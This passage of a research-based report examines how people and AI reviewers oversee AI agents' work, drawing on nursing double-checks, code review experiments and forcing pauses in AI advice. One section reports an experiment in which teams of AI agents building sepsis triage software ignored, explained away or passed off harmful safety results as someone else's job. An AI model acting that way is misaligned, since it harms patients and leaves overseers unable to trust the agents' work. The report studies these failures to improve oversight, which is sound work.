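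The forged email in the invoice example is more like the bad label. Two overseers who read the email and the agent's note about it can both approve the payment, even if neither is careless or influenced by the other. Keeping their verdicts separate wouldn't help much. The second overseer needs different evidence, such as the account number in a supplier file that the agent cannot edit.

### How much do people slack off when someone else is checking?

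The nursing trial also tested for social loafing by comparing nurses checking alone with nurses who went first in a double check. Early-career nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone. If that is a simple ratio, they caught about 58 per cent of errors as first checkers and 73 per cent alone.

Loafing on this scale doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Two independent nurses who each caught 58 per cent of errors would together catch about 82 per cent, still far more than the 67 per cent that double-checking achieved. The rest of the shortfall could come from errors that both nurses found hard to catch, or from second checkers who put in even less effort than the first.

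A pair does worse than one person working alone only if effort falls a long way. If a lone reviewer misses a share *q*, the pair breaks even when each member catches only 1 − √*q*. For an early-career nurse who misses 27 per cent alone, that break-even catch rate is 48 per cent.

Double-checking caught more errors overall, but Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure therefore seems to describe the individual nurse rather than the pair.

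People who review in pairs don't always loaf. In Cymek's experiment, members of pairs spent about as long on each image as people working alone. Each worked with a stranger whose results they couldn't see, so they had little reason to think their partner would make up for any loafing.

### When the second reviewer already knows the answer

Independent checks hardly ever happen on real wards. Before the trial, Westbrook's team had watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital required independent double checks for 3,563 of these and gave nurses step-by-step instructions and a flow chart. Nurses completed some kind of double check for 93.5 per cent of the 3,563 doses, but only 36 checks, or 1 per cent, were independent. Nearly all the others were primed checks, as in ISMP's example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units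 of insulin, can you check it?"

Where the rules required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 per 100 without. After adjustment, neither the number of errors nor their potential severity differed significantly. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Only 231 doses had an incomplete check or none, and nurses may have skipped checks when they were most sure of the dose, which weakens the comparison. The study also included just 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work.

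Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Among medicines that one nurse was allowed to give alone, the error rate was 29 per 100 doses when nurses asked for a second check and 37 per 100 when they didn't. Perhaps people check better when they have a doubt to settle, though the nurses who asked may have been more careful. Overseers of agents can also ask for a second check, but they have no reason to when an error is convincing.

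Some checks are primed because people don't see the point of independence. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered it essential and three quarters preferred to check together. Working conditions contribute too. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, crowded rooms, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse.

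Cymek's other experiment shows how a primed check affects effort. The second inspectors saw marks on the images, supposedly made by their partner. In the first 240 images, every target was correctly marked. In the last 80, targets still appeared but were no longer marked, as if the partner had become tired.

Second inspectors spent an average of 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. On the last 80 images, they found 34 per cent of the targets, compared with 44 per cent for first inspectors, though this difference could be due to chance. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone (67 per cent compared with 36), so a second check helped even when it was primed. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms, an average of 0.4 compared with 3.8 for first inspectors.

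A company can keep two checks of an agent's work independent more easily than a hospital can keep two checks of a drug independent. Two nurses at a bedside check the same syringe, but approval software can hide the first overseer's verdict until the second has recorded one. It can also hide the agent's recommendation, which is likely to influence both overseers.

### Can more reviewers make a system less safe?

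After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States sent more guards to its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Norman (2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*.

The extra parts of a system may all fail from one cause, as when damage to a DC-10 airliner cut all three of its hydraulic lines. People may shirk because others are also on duty. They may also take more risks because a system seems safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. A company could make this last mistake with agents by letting them handle larger payments because two people now approve each one.

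Norman suspects that shirking by reviewers contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Its switches had apparently been installed upside down, and more than 100 people had reviewed it without noticing. But nobody knows whether a smaller group would have found the mistake, so the case is weak evidence of shirking.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. In Bunn's alternatives, each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current level. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then:

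| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that nobody had measured which column is closest to the truth. He suggested finding out through exercises with mock attackers. A company could similarly use seeded errors to compare one reviewer with two. Bunn also thought that guards might become braver in a larger group, and that a small group might not have enough people for a two-person rule.

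Even in Sagan's version, the second guard helps. Shirking is a stronger argument against a fourth or fifth approver than against a second. But the model covers only shirking. Even when neither reviewer shirks, the second may add nothing if both rely on the same misleading evidence.

### When both reviewers gain from approving

The formula for independent reviewers also applies to corruption. If a quarter of officials would take a bribe, and a corrupt deal needs two officials who decide independently, about 6 per cent of deals should succeed (0.25 × 0.25).

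Schikora tested this at the University of Munich with 192 participants, who played a game for real money. A briber could send money to an official, who could keep it and return a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units and cost the official 4. It also cost the public 24, taken from other participants or from a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same people played together for ten rounds.

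With one official, 25 per cent of possible deals succeeded. With two, the rate rose to 47 per cent when each received the full bribe and 42 per cent when they split it, even though either official could have blocked a deal. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a one-minute online chat, the honest choice applied. Schikora attributes the increase to two people being better at working out that cooperating with the briber would be profitable over several rounds, which crowded out concern for the public.

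Other experiments found the opposite or mixed results. *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that the rule reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) instead required two people on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

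The officials in Schikora's game couldn't report each other, whereas members of a nuclear two-person team must. The two officials also had the same financial interest in the deal. A second approver is a poor safeguard if both approvers earn bonuses based on how many of an agent's tasks they approve, even if neither would take a bribe.

### Should hospitals keep double checks?

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Michigan dropped many of its double-checks, according to *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* (Konwinski, Miller and Steenland, 2021). It had run at least four projects in five years to make nurses follow the double-check rule, without any appreciable change in error rates. In intensive care, when a nurse scanned certain medicines, the computer locked until a second nurse signed. Finding that nurse took an average of 7.5 minutes and sometimes as long as 32.

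The unit went back to single checks for most of these medicines, though not for chemotherapy. In the following year, the rate of errors involving them fell from 1.21 to 0.78 per cent. But the full evaluation, which covered 4,417 children over 40 months, found no significant difference in reported errors, deaths or length of stay.

Reported errors are a weak measure here because someone has to notice an error before reporting it. If single-checking led nurses to overlook more mistakes, the reports might not show it. The figures for deaths and length of stay don't depend on anyone noticing errors, but most medication errors are probably too minor to affect either.

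The researchers who ran the 2026 trial concluded that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal rule, and that hospitals might gain more by improving how well nurses check alone. Westbrook would go further and end mandatory double-checking, leaving nurses to decide when they want a second opinion. One argument for focusing on single-checking is that early-career nurses working alone caught more errors than experienced nurses did, which suggests that experienced nurses could improve. But the trial did not test training in single-checking, and it showed that independent double-checking helped experienced nurses considerably, although nurses told the researchers that it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

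ISMP defends double checks but recommends far fewer of them. It advises choosing a few dangerous steps, deciding what each check should catch, and using something more reliable where possible. For example, a barcode scanner is better at confirming the right drug and patient, while a second nurse may be the best way to find a wrongly programmed infusion pump. ISMP cites studies in which independent checks found 95 per cent of errors, but those studies took place in pharmacies rather than at the bedside.

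For anyone writing a procedure, the most useful study that ISMP cites is a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for wrong-patient errors. Nurses caught 80 per cent of the errors when the checklist told them to verify the patient's identity, and 15 per cent when it did not. Telling the second person what to verify made a bigger difference than any of these studies found from adding a second person.

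Reviews of the research haven't settled the dispute. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) covers 13 studies and concludes that the evidence is insufficient. Only three were of good quality, and only one of those showed a significant benefit. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* counts two of the same three as favourable.

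Second opinions can work well elsewhere in medicine. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports on a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six emergency departments. Patients had fewer adverse events when doctors systematically checked each other's cases. One doctor often manages an emergency patient alone, so a colleague may catch more errors there than on a ward where a pharmacist and a barcode scanner have already checked the drug.

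### Can the second reviewer be an AI?

In breast cancer screening, an AI system has taken over part of the second reviewer's job. Two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram, because cancers are rare and easy to miss. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women that compared this practice with AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI gave each examination a risk score. Most mammograms then had one reader, and those with the highest scores had two. The radiologists could see the AI's score and, on riskier images, the places it had marked as suspicious.

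Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers without causing more false alarms, while two radiologists without AI detected 73.8 per cent. Women in the AI group had 12 per cent fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, though the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do with AI.

The AI decided which women needed two readers and replaced one of the readers for the rest, so the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI's marks and how much from using radiologists' time better. The radiologists saw the marks, so their checks were primed, but detection still rose. A primed check can evidently be worthwhile if the information comes from a source that is good at the task and makes different mistakes from the checker.

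An AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent whose work it checks, especially if both are copies of the same model. A different model with access to the bank's records would be more independent.

Adding AI reviewers can also fail in a way that resembles social loafing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. One task was to build software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that it must catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, so the agents had to prioritise either safety or cost.

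With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable ones. The gap doesn't always grow with capability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole. When they found a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as someone else's job. This happened because each agent had instructions for one part of the software and tended to stay within them.

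Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and a manager who reviewed everything. On the sepsis task, none of these closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work and also make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file.

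This experiment is only indirect evidence about second reviewers. The agents were choosing between conflicting goals, so a low safety score was not simply an error that someone had missed. But it suggests that companies should give a reviewer, whether a person or an AI, a specific result to verify and the authority to act on it.

For the packaging supplier's invoice, one overseer could call the supplier about the bank account while the other compares the amount with the order and the delivery record. If both called the supplier instead, they would have two chances to catch the fraud, but neither would check the amount.

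## What do code review experiments show about checklists and reading methods?

Software engineers have studied what to tell reviewers to check since the 1970s, because programmers routinely read each other's code to find errors. In several of their experiments, reviewers with a checklist found no more errors than reviewers without one. Telling reviewers what kind of error to look for helped a great deal in one experiment. Giving each reviewer a separate task with steps to follow helped in some experiments but not in others.

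### From inspection meetings to comments on a screen

Formal code review comes from IBM, where Fagan (1976), in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, recommends a team of about four: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from another project. Each member first studies the material alone. At the meeting, one member paraphrases it aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the team looks for errors. They record each error but don't try to fix it there. Meetings last no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. The moderator later confirms that the author has fixed every error, and if the fixes changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

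Paraphrasing every branch is a procedure, but Fagan also wanted inspectors to learn cues. He thought people needed teaching or prompting to find errors, so inspectors studied the most common error types from recent inspections and the clues that usually revealed them. The questions on his lists include whether the code tests the right condition and whether each branch leads to the right place.

At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of the design and code of one program found 82 per cent of the errors ever found in it. Testing found the rest, and no more appeared in the first six months of use. In a systems programming case, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Both figures leave out any errors that nobody found. Fagan also did not test the parts of the inspection separately, so his figures can't show whether the paraphrasing, the lists or the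 extra people contributed most to the results.

Inspections also take a lot of time. At Fagan's rates for systems programming, each person spends eight hours preparing to inspect 1,000 lines of code and almost seven hours in meetings. For a team of four, that is about 59 hours of work, not including the time to fix errors.

Most organisations now use a lighter process called *modern code review*. A programmer submits a change through a tool such as GitHub, and one or more colleagues read it when they have time and leave comments. This avoids the delay of arranging a meeting, but Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More* that it also removes much of the structure that was supposed to make inspections reliable.

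Reviewers mostly choose their own way of reading. In *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), experts whom others had recommended as great reviewers read real changes opportunistically, adapting their approach to each change instead of following fixed steps. Other common habits are less helpful. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study in which developers often judged unfamiliar code by the cues of familiar patterns or recent experience. According to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), files near the top of the list get a disproportionate share of the comments. Popular review tools sort files alphabetically, so an error may get less attention because of its file's name.

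### Unguided, checklist and scenario reading

Researchers often compare three ways of reading. In *unguided* reading, which they usually call ad hoc, reviewers decide for themselves what to look for and how. In *checklist* reading, they all answer the same questions. In *scenario* reading, each reviewer follows steps written for finding a particular class of error.

Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, compared all three methods with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecoms company. Participants reviewed requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, rather than code. The researchers wrote the scenarios by turning checklist questions into procedures. Some examples, in simplified wording, show the difference:

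| Checklist question | Step from a scenario |
|---|---|
| Are the requirements consistent with each other? | Write down the type, units and allowed values of each piece of data, then compare every use of it with these. |
| Does something use every output? | Name at least one function that uses each output. |
| Is every change of mode predictable? | For each mode, look for a series of events that would allow a switch to two different modes. |

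The checklist resembles a list of cues because a reviewer can answer its questions after skimming, while the scenarios resemble procedures. But they differ only in degree. A conscientious reviewer might list and compare all the data to answer the first checklist question, and a careless reviewer with a scenario might spend ten seconds looking for a series of events and then give up.

Participants worked in teams of three. Each spent up to two hours reading alone, and the team then met to compile its findings. One document described a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant, and the other a car's cruise control. They had 42 and 26 known faults, all of which had arisen naturally. The teams found these shares on average:

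| Method | Professionals, water level | Professionals, cruise control | Students, water level | Students, cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 24% | 27% | 43% | 31% |
| Checklist | 17% | 15% | 41% | 24% |
| Scenarios | 43% | 33% | 57% | 45% |

Scenarios did best in every comparison. The checklist never beat unguided reading, and among the professionals it did significantly worse. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered, yet teams with scenarios found more, so the checklist did not do worse because it left out too many kinds of fault.

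The professional results come from only 12 inspections by six teams, four of which used scenarios. The documents were shorter than real ones and mostly in a formal notation that few companies used. The student results, from 32 inspections, show the same ranking, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### Did the steps help, or did dividing up the work?

Unlike checklist teams, scenario teams had steps to follow, and each member looked for different faults. Three people with the same checklist may all find the same obvious faults, which is less likely when their tasks differ. Either advantage could explain the results.

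A later experiment helps to separate the effect of dividing up the work from the effect of giving reviewers steps to follow. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, gave 43 graduate students either scenarios or focused checklists. Both were written from a particular perspective, but only the scenarios told students how to proceed. The researchers found no evidence that this guidance helped students find more defects or find them faster, and students accepted the focused checklists more readily. This suggests that dividing up the work may have helped Porter and Votta's teams more than the steps did, although one experiment of this size could easily miss a modest benefit from the steps.

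Other results are mixed too. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) used the original team's materials and got partly different results. *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) cites some studies in which scenarios outperformed checklists and others in which explicit strategies did not help.

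Companies can act before researchers settle this. Assigning different risks to different overseers takes little effort and fits the research on double checks. The case for writing detailed steps is weaker, at least for overseers who already know how to look for the error.

Porter and Votta also found that teams of professionals discovered another 5.0 per cent of the faults in meetings on average, but lost 6.7 per cent that a member had found alone and the team left off its final list. Members may have talked each other out of real faults or forgotten what they had noticed. Fagan reported that most errors were found at the meeting, but his inspectors prepared mainly to understand the material, while Porter and Votta's had already spent up to two hours looking for faults. Overseers who compare notes could avoid such losses by recording their findings first and giving a reason for each one they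 drop.

### A checklist may tell people when to stop

Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, had twenty final-year computer science students in Nigeria review a 156-line program with 18 seeded errors. Half the students used a checklist and the rest read ad hoc. The researchers combined the individual results into four notional teams for each method and reported no significant difference between the methods. With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been likely to reach significance.

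Individually, students without the checklist found an average of 46 per cent of the errors, compared with 33 per cent for those with it. A standard *t*-test on these scores suggests that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* < 0.01). The number of false alarms was almost identical, 30 and 29, so students without the checklist weren't just reporting more of everything.

Students without the checklist spent longer on the review, an average of 59 minutes compared with 42. Perhaps those with the checklist stopped when they reached the end of it, while the others had no obvious stopping point. The data can't confirm this, and the students were reviewing code for the first time. Still, there is a plausible risk that overseers will take a completed checklist as proof that an agent's work is safe.

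### What happened when reviewers heard the word "security"

The clearest evidence about attention comes from Braz and colleagues, who asked 150 people, most of them professional software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that registered users for a web service. They had planted two security flaws in the code. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break.

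The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups got the same information plus a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a guide by OWASP, a software security foundation. The tailored one had seven, all relevant to the code. Two security engineers confirmed that each checklist had items pointing to both flaws. The software warned participants who left questions unanswered.

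| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to focus on security (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with general checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with tailored checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues write that reviewers who focused on security were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this is a ratio of odds. The group without instructions had 66 chances to find a flaw (33 people and two flaws) and took 8 of them, or 12 per cent. The other groups took 127 of 234, or 54 per cent. The ratio of the odds is:

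(127 ÷ 107) ÷ (8 ÷ 58) ≈ 8.6

The detection rate rose about 4.5-fold, a large effect for a short instruction. Neither checklist added a statistically significant gain, even though the tailored one contained only relevant questions.

Participants' explanations suggest why the instruction worked. Many of those without it had focused on other things, such as structure or readability, and three thought that finding the weak algorithm wasn't their responsibility. The only one who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about logging sensitive data, so already had that risk in mind.

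### Why the checklists added so little

The checklist groups had already been told that the review was about security, so the experiment shows what a checklist adds to that instruction, not what it would do alone. In the nursing simulation where one checklist item made a large difference, that item may have been the only thing directing nurses to the patient's identity. A checklist may help mainly when it directs attention to a risk that people would otherwise ignore.

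Some participants also lacked the knowledge to use their checklist. One considered the choice of MD5 and judged it a good one, not knowing how weak the algorithm was. Others read the list only after finishing the review, or ignored it. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful. Several went back to the code after reading an item and saw something they had missed.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. The results for the password in the log are compatible with the tailored checklist raising or lowering detection by about 20 percentage points. Braz and colleagues reported only whether people found the two real flaws, so the instruction may also have increased false alarms. Participants read the instruction once, before a single review, and it might have less effect on someone who sees the same sentence above every change for a year.

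Another worry is that people who look for one kind of error will overlook others. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes a related experiment in which seeing a colleague's comment about a bug did not lead reviewers to look for that type of bug at the expense of others. But a comment on one line is a weaker prompt than an instruction about the whole review.

These results suggest designing a checklist by starting with the risk and adding only what the reviewer needs to test for it. An item for the log could tell reviewers to list every value the program writes there and mark any that are private. An item for the algorithm could tell them to find its name and look it up in a list of banned algorithms, which someone who had never heard of MD5 could do correctly. Braz and colleagues did not test items written this way, so it is unknown whether they would work better than a simple instruction.

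### Walking reviewers through the code

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tried to make a checklist harder to skim. They hired 70 Java developers from an Indian outsourcing company and analysed the results of 67. One group reviewed code without guidance, another used an 18-item checklist shown beside the code, and a third used a guided version of the checklist. In the guided version, software highlighted one class or method at a time and showed only the questions relevant to it. Reviewers had to mark each item as checked before they could continue.

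Every developer reviewed a small change and two large ones. The average share of defects found was very low:

| | Unguided (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change (31 lines, 3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A (490 lines, 9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B (233 lines, 10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Average time for all three | 51 min | 52 min | 82 min |

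The guided checklist seemed to help with the small change, and the ordinary checklist seemed to help with large change B. But the results depended on the statistical test, and the researchers concluded that they could not establish a strong link between guidance and performance. The clearest difference was that people with the guided checklist took about 60 per cent longer on average, though the typical difference was smaller because a few very slow reviews raised the average.

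These developers were poorly placed to benefit from any review method. About 72 per cent did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked for more than eight hours that day. Over half found no defects in the small change. The guided checklist could direct them to the right method in the code and the right question about it, but they still had to recognise the defect.

In *Horizons*, a Swiss research magazine, Wurzel Gonçalves suggests that the guided version was less useful for complex changes because it restricted how reviewers worked. This explanation fits the observation that experts adapt their reading to the change, but the experiment is too weak to confirm it.

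Showing reviewers only one method at a time may also make some defects harder to find, because they are visible only to someone who compares distant parts of a program. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) summarises research in which reviewers with greater *working memory* capacity, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, found more of these defects. Larger and more complicated changes also made reviewers perform worse. A tool that displays the two related parts together could help, as could a rule that keeps changes small.

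*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* concludes that checklists can help with complex reviews but may reduce performance on simple ones, and that no strategy is best for everything.

### Reading the tests before the code

Reviewers can also change the order in which they read. Programmers often submit tests along with their code, and *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes a controlled experiment that compared reading the tests first with reading them last. Reviewers who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the code.

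This order seems especially useful when an agent has written both the code and the tests, since both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Reading the tests first, alongside the original request, makes it easier to notice what they don't cover. In the billing task, for example, a reviewer could look for a test with a refund before seeing how the program handles refunds.

People wrote the code and documents in these experiments, so the detection rates may not apply to agents, but the problem of attention probably does. Some participants in Braz and colleagues' study assumed that the programmer had dealt with security or that someone else would check it later. A reviewer could easily make the same assumptions about an agent that writes competent code, and there may be no one else to check it. The programmers who missed hidden defects in agent-written code also tended to check something other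 than the relevant risk.

The company can assign that risk before the agent starts, so that the agent's description of its work doesn't determine what the reviewer looks for. For the billing program, one reviewer could trace a refund from entry to the final total, and another could do the same for a cancelled charge. Each would have to work out a result, so neither could finish by deciding that the code looked reasonable.

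## Do waiting periods and forced pauses improve decisions?

A company can make reviewers slow down instead of telling them what to check. It might hold every large payment for a day, or withhold an AI's answer until the overseer has thought about the problem. In some experiments, withholding the answer led people to reject more wrong AI advice, though sometimes more good advice too. Holding an agent's action for a day is a different measure, and the case for it rests mostly on inference.

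### Three things a wait can do

A cooling-off period can let haste or emotion fade, give someone time to gather evidence, or give other people a chance to object. If the email about the packaging supplier's new bank account demands payment today, an overseer who returns to it tomorrow may feel less rushed. The overseer can also use the day to contact the supplier, or the company can notify the supplier of the change and see whether the supplier objects.

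Feeling less rushed helps overseers catch errors that were visible all along, such as a payment of €81,400 for an €18,400 invoice. It shouldn't help them catch a well-hidden error. A convincing forged email will look just as genuine the next morning, so rereading it doesn't change the chance of fraud.

Suppose 2 per cent of changes to bank details are fraudulent. The company writes to the contact named in each supplier's contract, and suppliers object within a day to 60 per cent of the fraudulent changes and none of the genuine ones. Of 1,000 changes, 8 of the 20 fraudulent ones and all 980 genuine ones would then draw no objection, so the chance that a change is fraudulent falls to 8 ÷ 988, or about 0.8 per cent, if no one objects. If the overseer calls instead, the supplier wrongly confirms 5 per cent of fraudulent changes and correctly confirms 99 per cent of genuine ones.

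| What happens during the day | Chance of fraud afterwards |
|---|---|
| The overseer rereads the email and it still looks genuine | 2% |
| The company notifies the supplier and nobody objects | 0.8% |
| The overseer calls and the supplier confirms the new account | 0.1% |

The supplier's silence is evidence only because the company told it about the change. If nobody outside the company knows about the payment, a day without objections is not evidence.

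### Waiting periods for guns, purchases and bank payments

Laws that make Americans wait a few days for a handgun rely largely on impulses fading. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, used changes in state laws since 1970 to estimate that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17 per cent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 per cent. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by a few per cent but did not significantly change homicides.

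The effect on suicide is therefore better supported than the effect on homicide. Neither team could assign laws to states at random, and a wait may also leave more time for a background check. Still, a suicidal crisis can pass within days, so there is good reason to expect a delay to help. A delay alone doesn't correct an overseer's belief in a forged email, so the result applies only to approvals made in haste.

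Consumers often get their cooling-off period after they have agreed to buy. American federal rules allow three business days to cancel many door-to-door sales, and EU law allows 14 days for most online purchases. Buyers seem to use these rights rarely. Sellers surveyed in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) generally reported few cancellations or none. Most buyers may have been satisfied, or sellers may have behaved better because buyers could cancel, so the low numbers don't prove that the right is useless.

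But under a consumer cooling-off rule, the sale stands unless the buyer cancels, whereas a gun buyer has to come back to collect the gun. A company that lets an agent's payment go through after 24 hours unless someone objects is following the consumer rule, and a busy overseer may never look at the payment again. Requiring a fresh approval at the end of the wait is closer to the gun laws.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to an extra 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives them time to contact the customer or the police. The effect is hard to isolate because in the same month Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud. Banks also need a cue to impose the hold, so a payment that arouses no suspicion goes through at the normal speed.

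### Making people wait for the AI's answer

Pauses in AI tools are much shorter. Designers call them *cognitive forcing functions*, steps that interrupt a quick judgement and make the person think before accepting an answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where a doctor might take a "diagnostic time-out" before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test of waiting periods and forced pauses with AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

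Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

- *Wait:* a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.
- *Ask:* the suggestion appeared only if the participant clicked a button.
- *Decide first:* participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people with a forcing design. The forcing design also raised the share who chose the right ingredient from 8 to 27 per cent. People working without any AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time, so the forcing design offset only part of the harm from the bad advice.

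Accuracy across all the questions was nearly the same without a forcing design (56 per cent) as with one (57 per cent). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy on the questions it got right fell from about 72 to 67 per cent with a forcing design. People caught more of the AI's errors but apparently made less use of its good advice.

The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether waiting works as well as deciding first. The wait was also quite different from a hold on a payment. It came before participants saw the suggestion, and Buçinca and colleagues expected them to use the time to form their own answer. An overseer whose company holds a payment has usually seen the agent's proposal already, and may have no picture to study.

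Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were less keen to use them, but these differences were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. User satisfaction is therefore a poor basis for choosing between approval screens.

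The researchers also concluded that the designs mainly helped people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy mental effort. This held for the full answer, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. But the other half of participants improved almost as much at finding the ingredient alone.

### Why accepting fewer wrong answers isn't enough

*Over-reliance* means following bad advice. *Appropriate reliance* means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both by looking only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Their measures amount to:

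- over-reliance rate = bad advice followed ÷ all bad advice
- appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that someone follows good and bad advice equally often. The first measure can improve without the second, as these invented results for 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad show:

| | No pause | Pause makes people more cautious | Pause improves their judgement |
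|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Bad advice followed | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 120 | 115 | 135 |

Over-reliance falls from 60 to 45 per cent with either kind of pause, but the cautious group makes fewer correct decisions than before. Accuracy falls much further when errors are rare. Among 1,000 payments with 5 wrong ones, the same increase in caution would stop an average of 0.75 more wrong payments (5 × 0.15) and block 199 more good ones (995 × 0.2).

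The ratio can also be misleading. Someone who follows only 10 pieces of good advice and 2 pieces of bad advice has a ratio of 5, the best so far, but makes just 108 correct decisions. An employer should also look at misses and false alarms separately.

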